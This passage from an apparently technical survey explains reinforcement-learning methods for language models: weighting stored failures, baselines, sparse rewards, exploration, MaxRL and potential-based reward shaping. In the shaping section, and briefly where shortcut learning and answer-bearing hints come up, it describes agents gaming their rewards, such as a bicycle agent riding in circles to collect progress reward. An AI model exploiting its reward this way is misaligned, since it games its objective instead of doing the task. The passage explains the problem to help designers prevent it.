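The developers of Kimi, another family of open-weight models, add a penalty to the training objective. Yao and colleagues explain that the result amounts to ordinary REINFORCE plus a squared term that keeps the policy close to an earlier version. Suppose the term is 0.25 × (log π/μ)² and a failure has an advantage of −1. The pull toward the earlier policy grows as the failure becomes rarer, and it balances the downward push when log π/μ = −2. A failure that had a probability of 0.1 under the earlier policy therefore settles at about 0.014.

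Huo and colleagues base the weight only on how unlikely the failure is now, so their method, DRPO, needs no record of μ. For a choice among separate actions, the weight is

min(1, (π/π₀)^β)

where π₀ is a threshold and β sets how fast the penalty fades below it. This table compares the weights on a failure stored at 0.1, with π₀ = 0.05 and β = 0.5 as an illustration:

| Rule | π = 0.1 | π = 0.01 | π = 0.001 |
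|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clipping at 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| TOPR | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| DRPO | 1 | 0.45 | 0.14 |

Without a limit, the failure's probability eventually falls exponentially with the number of updates, whereas under DRPO it falls only as a power of that number. With β = 1, for example, doubling the number of updates roughly halves the probability.

To test whether remote failures cause the damage, Huo and colleagues removed different groups of failures from a simulated task with continuous actions. Removing failures close to the current policy hardly affected how often training collapsed, while removing or capping the remote ones prevented collapse. The benefit was small on a real language model. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on a fixed collection of right and wrong answers to Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. The model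 trained with DRPO solved 15.7% of new puzzles within eight attempts, compared with 14.4% for both a variant of TOPR and the lowered baseline that Arnal and colleagues propose, and 8.5% for DPO.

### Setting the baseline below the average

Arnal and colleagues use plain REINFORCE on stored attempts and change only the baseline V. The baseline doesn't affect the average update in on-policy training, but this result no longer applies with stored attempts, where V determines the final policy.

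For a policy with a separate softmax score for every answer, they derived the end point exactly. If V is below the average reward V̄ of the stored attempts, repeated updates lead to

π(y) = max(0, μ(y)(r(y) − V) − τ) / (V̄ − V)

where τ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the stored attempts contain two right answers, A (30%) and B (20%), and a wrong answer C (50%), with rewards of 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.5, and the end points are:

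| Baseline V | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 (the average) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With a baseline of 0, failures have no effect on training, and both right answers keep their original proportions. Raising the baseline V reduces variety, and only one answer remains when V reaches the average reward. In a test with 100 actions, the policy kept many of them while V was below the average of 0.54, but only one once V reached that value. The remaining action may not be the best one, because the rule favours actions that were already common. Further rounds of training can't bring the others back.

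This result is compatible with the argument that penalties on stored failures have no limit. At V = 0.4, the score of C keeps falling forever even though the probabilities settle at 80%, 20% and 0%. The falling score does no harm in a table that stores each score separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for every answer, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the network will be stable.

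Arnal and colleagues tested language models with eight attempts per problem and rewards of +1 and −1. They updated the policy that generated the attempts only every 250 steps. When the baseline was the mean reward of the eight attempts at a problem, all seven runs of Llama 3.1 8B on MATH collapsed. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training stable. Baselines above the mean made the collapse happen sooner, while baselines far below it slowed learning.

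In the running example the mean reward is −0.5, so the lowered baseline is −0.6. Each success gets +1.6 and each failure −0.4, so the totals are 3.2 for successes and 2.4 for failures, instead of 3 for each. GRPO and similar methods, which keep the two totals equal, are therefore exactly at the critical point if the data are stale.

Huo and colleagues find the same boundary for policies that draw actions from a bell curve. Let m₊ be the average successful action, m₋ the average failed one, and ρ the total weight of failures divided by that of successes. The centre of the curve settles at

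m₊ + (m₊ − m₋) × ρ/(1 − ρ)

If successes average 2 and failures average 1, the centre settles at 3 for ρ = 0.5, at 5 for ρ = 0.75 and at 11 for ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 1 it keeps drifting away. A moderate weight on failures therefore moves the policy beyond the successes it has seen, which can help if the best action lies in that direction.

Lowering the baseline teaches the model to repeat its failures on problems it never solves. If all eight attempts fail, the mean reward is −1 and the lowered baseline is −1.1, so each failure gets an advantage of +0.1. The effect is weak, and a designer can avoid it by dropping groups in which every attempt fails.

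Another group found mixed results. In one off-policy comparison in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), the lowered baseline averaged 48.4% on seven benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. It did better than GRPO on the four easier or broader tests but worse on all three competition sets, including the AIME.

### The lowered baseline as pessimism

Lowering the baseline by an amount d adds d to every advantage, so the update becomes

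update with the mean baseline + d × (average direction of all stored attempts)

The second part is ordinary imitation of the policy that produced the data, including its failures. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) connects this imitation to offline reinforcement learning's pessimism about anything outside the recorded data.

Training with the lowered baseline has been shown to be equivalent, under certain conditions, to a game against an opponent. Among the reward functions that fit the recorded rewards, the opponent chooses the one that makes the policy look worst compared with the stored attempts. The policy then does as well as it can under that function. If an answer seems good only because the data contain nothing like it, the opponent can give it a low reward, so the policy gains little by producing it.

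Cao and colleagues' guarantee for the mean baseline requires stored attempts that cover everything any candidate policy might do. With the lowered baseline, the attempts only need to cover what one good policy would do, and training does nearly as well as that policy.

The theory doesn't fully explain the experiments by Arnal and colleagues. It requires a KL penalty, which those experiments didn't use. The shift in the proof also shrinks as the number of problems n grows. With m attempts per problem, the shift is (m − 1)/(2m√n), or about 0.005 for eight attempts at each of 7,500 problems. That is far smaller than the 0.1 that worked in practice, although the proof was not meant to find the best value.

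### How many failures to use

TOPR and the lowered baseline lead to opposite advice about the balance between successes and failures. With rewards of +1 and −1, a baseline c and a share p of successes in the data, Le Roux and colleagues calculate the effective share of successes as

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c)]

In the running example, the mean baseline of −0.5 gives an effective share of 50%, and the lowered baseline of −0.6 gives 57%. TOPR worked best on both GSM8K and MATH when the effective share was 10–20%. In the running example, that would require a baseline between about 0.14 and 0.5, well above the mean.

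The difference probably comes from TOPR's fading weights, which reduce each failure's influence as it becomes unlikely and so let TOPR put more weight on failures. Without fading weights, the designer has to keep the total push from failures below that from successes. Raising the baseline without either safeguard would strengthen the push from failures, and nothing would weaken it as they become unlikely.

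Le Roux and colleagues also changed the balance by keeping only the first success from 64 attempts at each problem and filling the rest of the batch with randomly chosen failures. After several rounds on GSM8K, pass@1 was 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for random selection. This method worked less well in the early rounds on MATH, where the model had few successes to spare.

In simulated tasks by Huo and colleagues, giving failures moderate weight raised the agent's reward in new situations above what successes alone achieved, but too much weight caused collapse. They had designed the tasks so that the best action lay beyond the recorded successes, in the direction away from nearby failures. The results therefore show that learning from failures can help an agent generalise, but not how often it does.

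A designer can tell the two kinds of damage apart by tracking the average log-probability of stored successes and failures separately. If the average for failures keeps falling long after they have become rare, the remedy is fresher attempts or a fading weight. If the average for successes falls too, even when the attempts are fresh, the failures probably share too many correct steps with the successes, and a fading weight won't help much.

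## Getting a first success when rewards are rare

All the methods covered so far for weighting successes against failures work only if the policy sometimes succeeds. If its solve rate on a problem is 0.001, a batch of 64 attempts contains a success only about 6% of the time. The other 94% of batches produce no gradient under GRPO and contain no examples for methods that train only on successes.

| Solve rate | Chance of a success in 8 attempts | Chance in 64 attempts | Attempts for an even chance | Bits per attempt, at most |
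|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.6% | almost 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 90% | almost 100% | 3 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% | 69 | 0.08 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 693 | 0.01 |

The last column is the entropy of the checker's verdict:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *bits per sample* uses this formula to compare reinforcement learning with supervised learning, which shows the model the right answer. If the model's solve rate is p, seeing the right answer gives −log₂ p bits. At a solve rate of 0.01, that is 6.6 bits, compared with an average of 0.08 for a pass/fail verdict. The average is low because most verdicts on hard problems are predictable failures. At a solve rate of 0.001, a failure gives about 0.0014 bits and a success about 10.

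A pass-or-fail reward gives less information per token as attempts get longer. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord guesses that an attempt at a software task that takes a person an hour and a half may use a million tokens. The reward would then give at most one bit per million tokens, compared with his figure of about three bits per token for ordinary pre-training.

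### What the bit count leaves out

These figures are upper limits for one family of algorithms. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* derives the limit from the REINFORCE update, which multiplies a direction, ∇ log π, by an advantage. The direction depends only on what the policy wrote, so all the update's information about the reward comes from the advantage, which is a single number. A policy that never earns a reward learns nothing from these updates, whatever the limit. An agent that also learned to predict its surroundings could learn more from the same attempt.

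The count also doesn't measure what the bits are about. In one of the company's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, yielding at most 320,000 bits. An add-on with 3 million trainable parameters can hold that much, and training such add-ons reached the same accuracy as training the whole 8-billion-parameter model.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, a self-described speculative essay from 2026, proposes that reinforcement learning can work with so little information because the one bit in a reward concerns the task itself, while most of the bits in pre-training concern incidental wording. The essay argues that if bits per token determined how well a method works, imitating successful attempts token by token should far outperform policy gradients. It doesn't, which is consistent with the comparisons between RAFT and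 GRPO in an earlier section.

Ord suggests that the shortage of bits makes a model very good at the tasks it trained on but improves it little elsewhere. If so, agents trained with sparse rewards would generalise differently, but Ord does not test this hypothesis.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Before language models, the best-known test of sparse rewards was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an explorer collects keys and treasure in rooms full of traps. Reaching the first key takes a series of correct manoeuvres, and their probabilities multiply. If there were six manoeuvres and random play got each right 10% of the time, it would reach the key once in a million tries. According to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare,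 Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) reports that most published agents averaged close to zero points and never saw most of the 24 rooms on the first level.

Their remedy was a **novelty bonus**, an extra reward for situations the agent has rarely seen. Simple counting fails because hardly any screen ever repeats exactly. They instead trained a model to estimate how probable each screen is, and compared its estimate before seeing the screen once more (ρ) with its estimate afterwards (ρ′). This gives a **pseudo-count**:

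N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If one more look raises the model's estimate from 1% to 1.98%, the screen is still fairly new and N, the approximate number of past visits, is about 1. If the estimate rises only to 1.01%, N is about 99. The bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a completely new screen, 0.05 after one visit and 0.005 after a hundred.

The agent learned to pass through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points. Optimistic initial estimates, which worked well in Koenig's corridor, helped in only one of the five hard games that Bellemare and colleagues tried.

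*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) replaced the visit count with a prediction error. One network has fixed random parameters, and a second learns to predict its output. The second network's error is larger on unfamiliar screens, and the agent receives that error as a bonus reward. This was the first method to beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state, and it occasionally finished the first level.

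An exploration bonus fades once the agent has visited a place, so the agent may have no incentive to return to the edge of the area it has explored. Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues published in 2019, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, restores the game to one of them and explores from there. It averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge without any knowledge specific to the game. Restoring a saved state is easy in a simulator but usually impossible in the physical world.

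Go-Explore then turned its best routes into a robust policy using a technique from *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*. Each attempt starts from a state in a successful recording, near the end at first and then earlier as the agent improves. In the example with six manoeuvres, an agent that starts just before the last one succeeds in one attempt in ten instead of one in a million.

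### Hindsight experience replay

In 2017, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI introduced **hindsight experience replay**, which changes the goal after the attempt. It suits tasks in which the agent receives a goal along with the state, such as the spot to which a robot arm should slide a puck. The reward is −1 for each step the puck is away from the goal and 0 for each step it is there. If an attempt lasts 60 steps and the puck never reaches the goal, the return is −60, whether the puck stopped just short or never moved.

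Suppose the goal is 80 centimetres away and the puck stops at 50. The algorithm stores the attempt twice, once with the real goal and once as if the goal had been 50 centimetres. In the second version, the steps on which the puck rests at 50 earn the success reward of 0, so the agent has a success to learn from. Its network takes the goal as an input, so what it learns about 50 centimetres also helps with 60, and later with 80. The policy was aiming for 80 centimetres when it made the attempt, so the method needs an off-policy learner.

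In a toy task, the agent had to match a pattern of bits by flipping one bit at a time. Deep Q-learning solved the task for patterns of up to 13 bits on its own and up to 50 with relabelling. Deep Q-learning can't handle the continuous movements of a robot arm, so the researchers trained a simulated arm with another off-policy learner, deep deterministic policy gradients (DDPG). DDPG learned to push, slide and pick up objects only with relabelling.

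In *Effects of Sparse Rewards of Different Magnitudes in the Speed of Learning*, Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020) tested harsher and milder rewards on the sliding task. An extra −1 on every step gave one of the best results. When the agent received an extra +1 on more than half of the steps, it hardly learned.

This result is better evidence that the gap between the rewards for success and failure matters than that their sign does. About 80% of the training data consisted of relabelled steps, whose reward stayed at 0. With an extra +1, an ordinary failed step also earns 0, so a relabelled success looks no better than a failure. An extra −1 instead doubles the gap. Vargas and colleagues expect that raising the relabelled reward to +1 would have helped. They also used only one random seed for training.

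Relabelling a failed attempt as a success at whatever it achieved works when any outcome could have been the goal. It is less useful for mathematics problems, because a wrong answer to one problem is rarely the right answer to another worth posing.

### Why language models often skip the search

A language model with random parameters and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce a given five-token answer on average once in 10²⁵ tries. Pre-training removes nearly all of this search. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 63% of the MATH test problems before Zhu and colleagues trained it, and the starting model for R1-Zero solved 15.6% of the 2024 AIME. At these solve rates, a group of eight or sixteen attempts often contains a success, so a plain policy gradient is enough.

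Where pre-training isn't enough, developers add an imitation stage, training the model on text that resembles the behaviour they want so that some attempts succeed when reinforcement learning begins. *ZeroHero* (2026) applies this to agents with at most 50 million parameters. The small agent first imitates a larger model's successful attempts in the same environment, then learns from rewards.

This head start also affects what the model learns. Patel argues that if a narrow trick and a general strategy both earn the reward, the model will sample the trick far more often, and training will strengthen it until the general strategy almost disappears. The three-answer example at the end of the section on baselines shows that this is mathematically possible, but it is unclear how often it happens in practice.

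### Training from zero

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) chose a task that their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved. The prompt lists the connections in a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model has to write out the path from the centre to the end of a given branch.

They tried four methods, and all of them stayed at zero:

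- Dr. GRPO had no contrast to learn from.
- VinePPO scores each step by how much it changes the share of successful continuations, and no continuation succeeded.
- A method that rewards progress as judged by a second policy had the same problem. With a stronger second policy it did produce a signal, but the answers often degenerated into repetition.
- Training for the best of several attempts puts very large weights on failures when nearly everything fails, and this too could make the model repeat characters.

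The first three ran into a lack of successes. The last resembles the damage from unbalanced penalties in earlier sections.

Adding easier problems to the training data allowed Dr. GRPO to learn the hard task. Half of the training problems were networks with five branches of five nodes, which the model could sometimes solve. A model trained on this mixture solved about 85% of the hard problems. One trained only on the easier networks solved about 65%, so the procedure it learned from rewards on those networks also worked on harder ones.

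Adding easy problems to the training mixture doesn't always help a model solve hard ones. When the easy problems had two branches of five nodes each, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. When they had five branches of two nodes each, it learned to look the answer up in the list without backtracking. Each shortcut solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half, so the average reward levelled off at about 0.5. When rewards plateau like this, it helps to look at the two halves separately.

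It is hard to know in advance which variants will teach the right procedure. Prakash and Buvanesh mixed all three easier kinds of problem with the hard ones in one training set, and the model learned to solve all four kinds. Mixing them is a sensible default, though the evidence comes from one small model and one artificial task. A **curriculum** instead starts with easy problems and adds harder ones as the solve rate rises.

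When a task has no natural easier version, the designer may be able to supply part of a solution, as with the recording of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Suppose a proof has five steps and the model gets each one right 20% of the time. It solves the whole proof 0.032% of the time (0.2⁵), so 64 attempts have a 2% chance of including a success. If the model is given the first three steps, its solve rate rises to 4% and the chance of a success in 64 attempts rises to 93%. The designer then has to shorten the hint as the model improves, because otherwise the model learns only to finish proofs. Hints that contain the final answer, like those Zelikman and colleagues used in STaR, add the risk that the model can write faulty reasoning and still state the right answer.

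### Ranking the failures

If all eight attempts fail, the model can still learn from them, provided the designer can tell better failures from worse ones. Suppose a program must pass ten tests to succeed, and the eight attempts pass 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 7. If the reward is the number of tests passed, the mean is 2 and the advantages run from −2 to +5, so the update most strongly favours the program that passed seven.

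Ranking attempts, like any graded reward, helps only if higher-ranked attempts are closer to success. A program may pass seven tests only because those tests are trivial. Ranking by something unrelated to the task, such as length or confidence, separates the attempts without giving the model information about what would succeed. The raised baseline in *CoRPO* avoids reinforcing these failed attempts, but pushing the model away from everything it tried is a poor way to find a rare answer.

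Prakash and Buvanesh did not test ranking attempts by partial results, and the methods that failed in their tests show how hard it is to get a useful signal from the attempts alone. Ranking is worth trying when a checker can verify part of an answer, but easier problems are the safer choice when it can't.

### Long tasks with one reward at the end

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 50-step task about 8% of the time and a 100-step task about 0.6% of the time. More attempts can make up for this. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many it takes.

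Researchers trained small language models from scratch on text games where the only reward was for leaving a room in time. A key usually opens the chest that blocks the exit, but it fails by chance 20% of the time. In about one game in twenty, the key never works and the player needs a hammer. After two failures, the hammer is the better choice. The researchers controlled how often a model would try the hammer by editing the games in the pre-training text.

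Nine of 10 runs with small groups learned the switch when it appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions in the text, but none of 90 runs learned it when it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer. At these lower rates, training kept rewarding the key and reduced the hammer's already small probability by a quarter to a half.

The researchers used the untrained model to calculate how many groups would include at least one attempt that switched and won, and this number predicted whether a run would learn to switch. With about 10 such groups over the whole run, one run in ten learned to switch. With 35, half did, and with 80, nine in ten did. The number also predicted the effect of allowing more attempts. With four to eight times as many, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that had seemed out of reach.

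This has consequences for how to spend attempts:

- **Prefer more groups to larger ones.** Of ten runs that spent their 102,400 attempts on 400 groups of 256, only one learned to switch. Only about 20 of the 400 problems called for the hammer, which is too few however large the groups are.
- **Repeat problems.** Showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 10 out of 10.
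- **Continue a run that seems stuck.** Splitting one budget into eight restarts from the untrained model cut the successes from 9 in 10 to 3 in 10.

The advice on group size matters less when every problem is equally hard. At a solve rate of 0.001, splitting 102,400 attempts into groups of 4 gives about 102 groups with at least one success, while splitting them into groups of 256 gives about 90.

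The games had nine pairs of obstacle and usual tool, and most runs learned to switch tools on all nine or on none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. A sparse reward for success had taught it a general rule: if the usual tool keeps failing, try the other one. This is evidence that sparse rewards can teach more than narrow habits, although the nine cases were nearly identical in structure.

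The figure of 35 is specific to these games. A lower learning rate doubled or tripled it, and a KL penalty or GRPO's division by σ raised it by about half. The largest model had 85 million parameters. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could not yet repeat the test on a 7-billion-parameter model because that model did not play whole games reliably. A designer can still use the method by estimating the solve rate before training and calculating how many groups with a success the budget would produce.

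### Giving rare successes more weight

Once successes appear, the designer can make each one count for more. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called MaxRL that divides the advantage by the group's mean reward:

A = (r − mean) / mean

If one of eight attempts succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125. Subtracting the mean gives the success an advantage of 0.875, and dividing that by the mean raises it to 0.875/0.125 = 7.

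| Successes out of 8 | Success, mean subtracted | Success, GRPO | Success, MaxRL | Failure, MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.88 | +2.65 | +7 | −1 |
| 2 | +0.75 | +1.73 | +3 | −1 |
| 4 | +0.50 | +1.00 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.13 | +0.38 | +0.14 | −1 |

MaxRL still balances successes and failures within each group, but it gives a problem with one success seven times the total weight of a problem with seven successes. The other two methods give both problems the same total weight.

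The formula comes from a different objective. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average solve rate p, while MaxRL aims at the average of log p. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.02 adds as much to log p as raising it from 0.5 to 1. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, and it can also be written as

∇ log p = ∇ pass@1 + ½ ∇ pass@2 + ⅓ ∇ pass@3 + …

Ordinary training keeps only the first term of the series for log p. With a group of eight attempts, MaxRL keeps the first seven on average, so larger groups bring the objective closer to log p as well as reducing noise.

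Tajwar and colleagues tested this on image classification, where log p can be maximised directly. Starting from a very low solve rate, REINFORCE made almost no progress even with many attempts per image, while MaxRL came close to the direct method. In a maze task, MaxRL did better with 4 attempts per maze than RLOO did with 128, and with 16 it did better than GRPO did with 128. These models had first imitated some solutions, so their solve rate was not zero.

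Two Qwen3 models trained with MaxRL matched or beat the same models trained with GRPO on four math benchmarks. At large k, their pass@k was higher than that of both the GRPO-trained and untrained models in seven of eight comparisons. In a long run on grade-school math problems, GRPO and RLOO peaked after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30.

MaxRL produces no update from a group of attempts with no success, and it works only with pass-or-fail rewards. It also makes updates depend on a few attempts. At a solve rate of 0.01, 92% of groups of eight attempts have no success and contribute nothing, while most of the others have one success, which gets a weight of 7. Decugis and colleagues found that focusing on hard problems makes each update more informative but noisier.

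A wrong answer that the checker accepts gets the same weight as a correct one. If the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, about 8% of groups on a problem the model can't solve contain a false success, usually with a weight of 7. A designer who uses MaxRL on very hard problems should first read a sample of the accepted answers.

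## Adding intermediate rewards

When an agent rarely reaches its goal, the designer can also reward it for getting closer. Researchers call this **reward shaping**, and it can go wrong even in simple tasks. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

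### Why circling paid

Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away, and the agent gets +1 for every metre it moves closer and nothing for moving away. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000. Riding in a circle with a radius of 20 metres brings the bicycle about 40 metres closer and then takes it back again, so each lap earns about 40. After 26 laps the agent has earned more than it would from the straight ride, and it can keep circling to earn more.

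*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) shows the same fault in an example with four positions in a row and a goal beyond the last one. Every move gives −1, except the move into the goal, which gives 100, so the straight route returns 97. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each forward move between positions. A forward move now gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1, so moving forward and back gives 1 in total. The straight route now returns 106, but an agent that first goes back and forth a hundred times gets 206.

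### Potentials

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its **potential**, which is higher for states that look closer to success. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Their theorem is that the best policies with this extra reward are exactly the best policies without it. They also proved that no other form of added reward is safe in general. Any other form can make a worse policy look best in some task, unless the designer knows more about the task.

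The proof for attempts that end is a short sum. In an attempt with three moves, the discounted extra rewards are:

first move: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

second move: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

third move: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. For N moves, the result is

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

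The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), the potential of the state it starts in, so this term lowers the return of every policy equally. The other term depends on where the attempt ends. It disappears if the designer sets the potential of every final state to 0, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks this term to 0.

In Klassen's example, suppose the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the goal has 0, and there is no discounting:

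| Added reward | Step forward | Step back | Forward and back | Move into the goal | Straight route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 | 100 | 97 |
| +3 for each step forward | +2 | −1 | +1 | 100 | 106 |
| Change in potential | +2 | −4 | −2 | 91 | 97 |

A step forward earns as much as it did with the simple bonus, but a step back now incurs a penalty of 3 in addition to the usual −1. This penalty exactly cancels the bonus the agent earned by advancing. Without discounting, the extra rewards around any loop must add up to zero, so a designer who rewards progress must also penalise retreat. For the bicycle, riding a metre away from the goal would earn −1, and a full lap would earn nothing.

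### Three ways to lose the guarantee

A potential left on a final state can reverse the agent's choice. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an attempt can end in two states. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9 and a starting potential of 0, the shaped returns are 900 and 109, so the agent picks the ending with no reward. Cancelling only the extra reward on the last move doesn't solve the problem, because the potentials of the states just before the end could reverse the choice in the same way. A time limit also ends an attempt, so the state in which time runs out needs a potential of 0 on that occasion, even if the agent passes through it in other attempts.

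The added reward must also use the same discount factor as the returns, as *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) notes. Suppose returns use γ = 0.9 but the designer adds the undiscounted difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If a step forward adds 3, the step back subtracts 3 one move later, when it counts for only 2.7, so the agent gains 0.3 in extra reward from each loop.

The third way is to change the potential during training. *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential is a learned estimate updated along with the policy. Grześ cites earlier work in which changing potentials are still safe under fairly mild conditions.

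### Shaping as a head start

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learner gets the same benefit if the designer puts the potential into its initial estimates. Suppose one learner starts with all estimates at 0 and receives shaping rewards. A second receives none, but its estimate for every action in state s starts at Φ(s). Both move from a state with potential 2 to one with potential 3, with no reward from the task itself, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9:

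- The first learner gets a shaping reward of 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, and its estimate rises from 0 to 0.35.
- The second compares its old estimate, 2, with 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and its estimate rises from 2 to 2.35.

The two learners keep making identical corrections as long as they have the same experiences. The second learner's estimates stay higher by Φ(s), but the difference is the same for every action in a state, so both prefer the same action. This result holds for nearly all the usual ways of choosing actions, because they depend only on the differences between the actions' estimates. When the values are stored in a table, Wiewiora recommends filling in the potentials at the start. Shaping can still be useful where no such table exists.

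The ideal potential for each state is its value under the best policy. The best possible return in the shaped task is then 0 from every state, and the agent can recognise a good move from its immediate result. A designer who knew those values wouldn't need to train an agent, but a rough estimate can help. Klassen describes a grid in which every move gives a reward of −1 and goes in the intended direction about 80% of the time. Ng and colleagues set each square's potential to minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, so a square eight moves away had a potential of −10.

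A bad estimate can slow learning even though the best policy stays the same. If the potentials are too low, the agent starts pessimistic and may search as inefficiently as in Koenig's corridor. Müller and Kudenko (2025) stress in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the benefit of shaping also depends on the agent's initial estimates and the task's own rewards.

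For policy-gradient learners, shaping is instead equivalent to subtracting a baseline that varies from state to state, which doesn't change the average update. By the same telescoping sum, the shaped return from any state s onwards is the original return minus Φ(s). In ordinary GRPO, shaping lowers every total reward in the group by the same Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group mean removes this shift. Shaping that obeys the theorem can therefore make a plain policy gradient less noisy, but if the agent never solves a task, the average update is still zero, however good the potential. The language-model methods that do provide a signal when every attempt fails give up part of the theorem's guarantee.

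### Rewards for single tool calls

A language-model agent may search, open files and run programs dozens of times before it answers. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes three ways to reward such an attempt: a reward for the final answer alone, a single total, given at the end, that also includes intermediate rewards, and a separate reward for each turn. Only the third method directly shows which turn helped.

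Designers can estimate the value of a turn in several ways. A **process reward model** is a second model trained to score single steps, often using human labels. Other methods, such as VinePPO, measure how much a step changes the share of continuations that succeed, but this takes a lot of compute.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use a cheaper measure for agents that answer questions by searching documents. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model calculates how probable the known right answer is, given everything the agent has found so far. The gap d is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus a small constant. A tool call earns

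log (d before the call / d after the call)

Suppose an agent makes four calls. A search returns a list of links and leaves the gap at 2.0. Opening a document reduces it to 1.0, finding a passage reduces it to 0.25, and a misleading page raises it to 0.5. The rewards are 0, +0.69, +1.39 and −0.69. Their sum, 1.39, depends only on the first and last gaps, so adding useless searches earns nothing. Using the ratio also gives a larger reward for reducing a gap from 0.2 to 0.1 than from 5.1 to 5.0.

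The first search in this example gets a reward of 0, although it led to the useful document. Tao and colleagues therefore credit each call with a weighted average of its own reward and those of the next two calls, which gives the search +0.59. They add this credit, with a small weight, to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

They trained two models on questions that required several documents, with eight attempts per question and up to 60 tool calls per attempt. These are the scores in percent:

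| Model and test | Untrained | GRPO | With rewards for tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, BrowseComp-Plus | 7.2 | 30.0 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, average of four tests | 13.4 | 29.5 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, BrowseComp-Plus | 8.4 | 36.4 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, average of four tests | 16.7 | 32.5 | 38.1 |

BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection of documents, as the training did. The other three tests use the live web, and one of them is in Chinese. Agents trained with the extra rewards did better than GRPO agents on all of them, so the benefit wasn't limited to the documents used in training.

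On the smaller model, raising the weight on tool-call rewards first improved the BrowseComp-Plus score to 35.6% and then lowered it to 31.1%. Crediting each call with changes that came too many steps later lowered the score to 28.9%, below GRPO's score. Each setting had only one training run, so the small differences mean little. The method also needs a short, known answer, which a task such as repairing a database doesn't have.

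### Measuring progress on long tasks

In *Tev*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) build each task backwards so that they can measure progress. A program generates a complete, correct result, such as a retailer's sales database, and then damages the files in known ways. The agent has to repair them with command-line tools. Because the correct output of every stage is known, a scorer can compare the agent's files with it after each turn and calculate the agent's progress Φ, between 0 and 1. A stage scores no higher than the stages it depends on, so a table loaded 90% correctly from data that are only 40% correct counts as 40%.

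Each turn earns the change in progress, so undoing finished work costs the agent what it earned. Over a whole attempt the changes add up to

return = (1 if the submitted work passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ at the end

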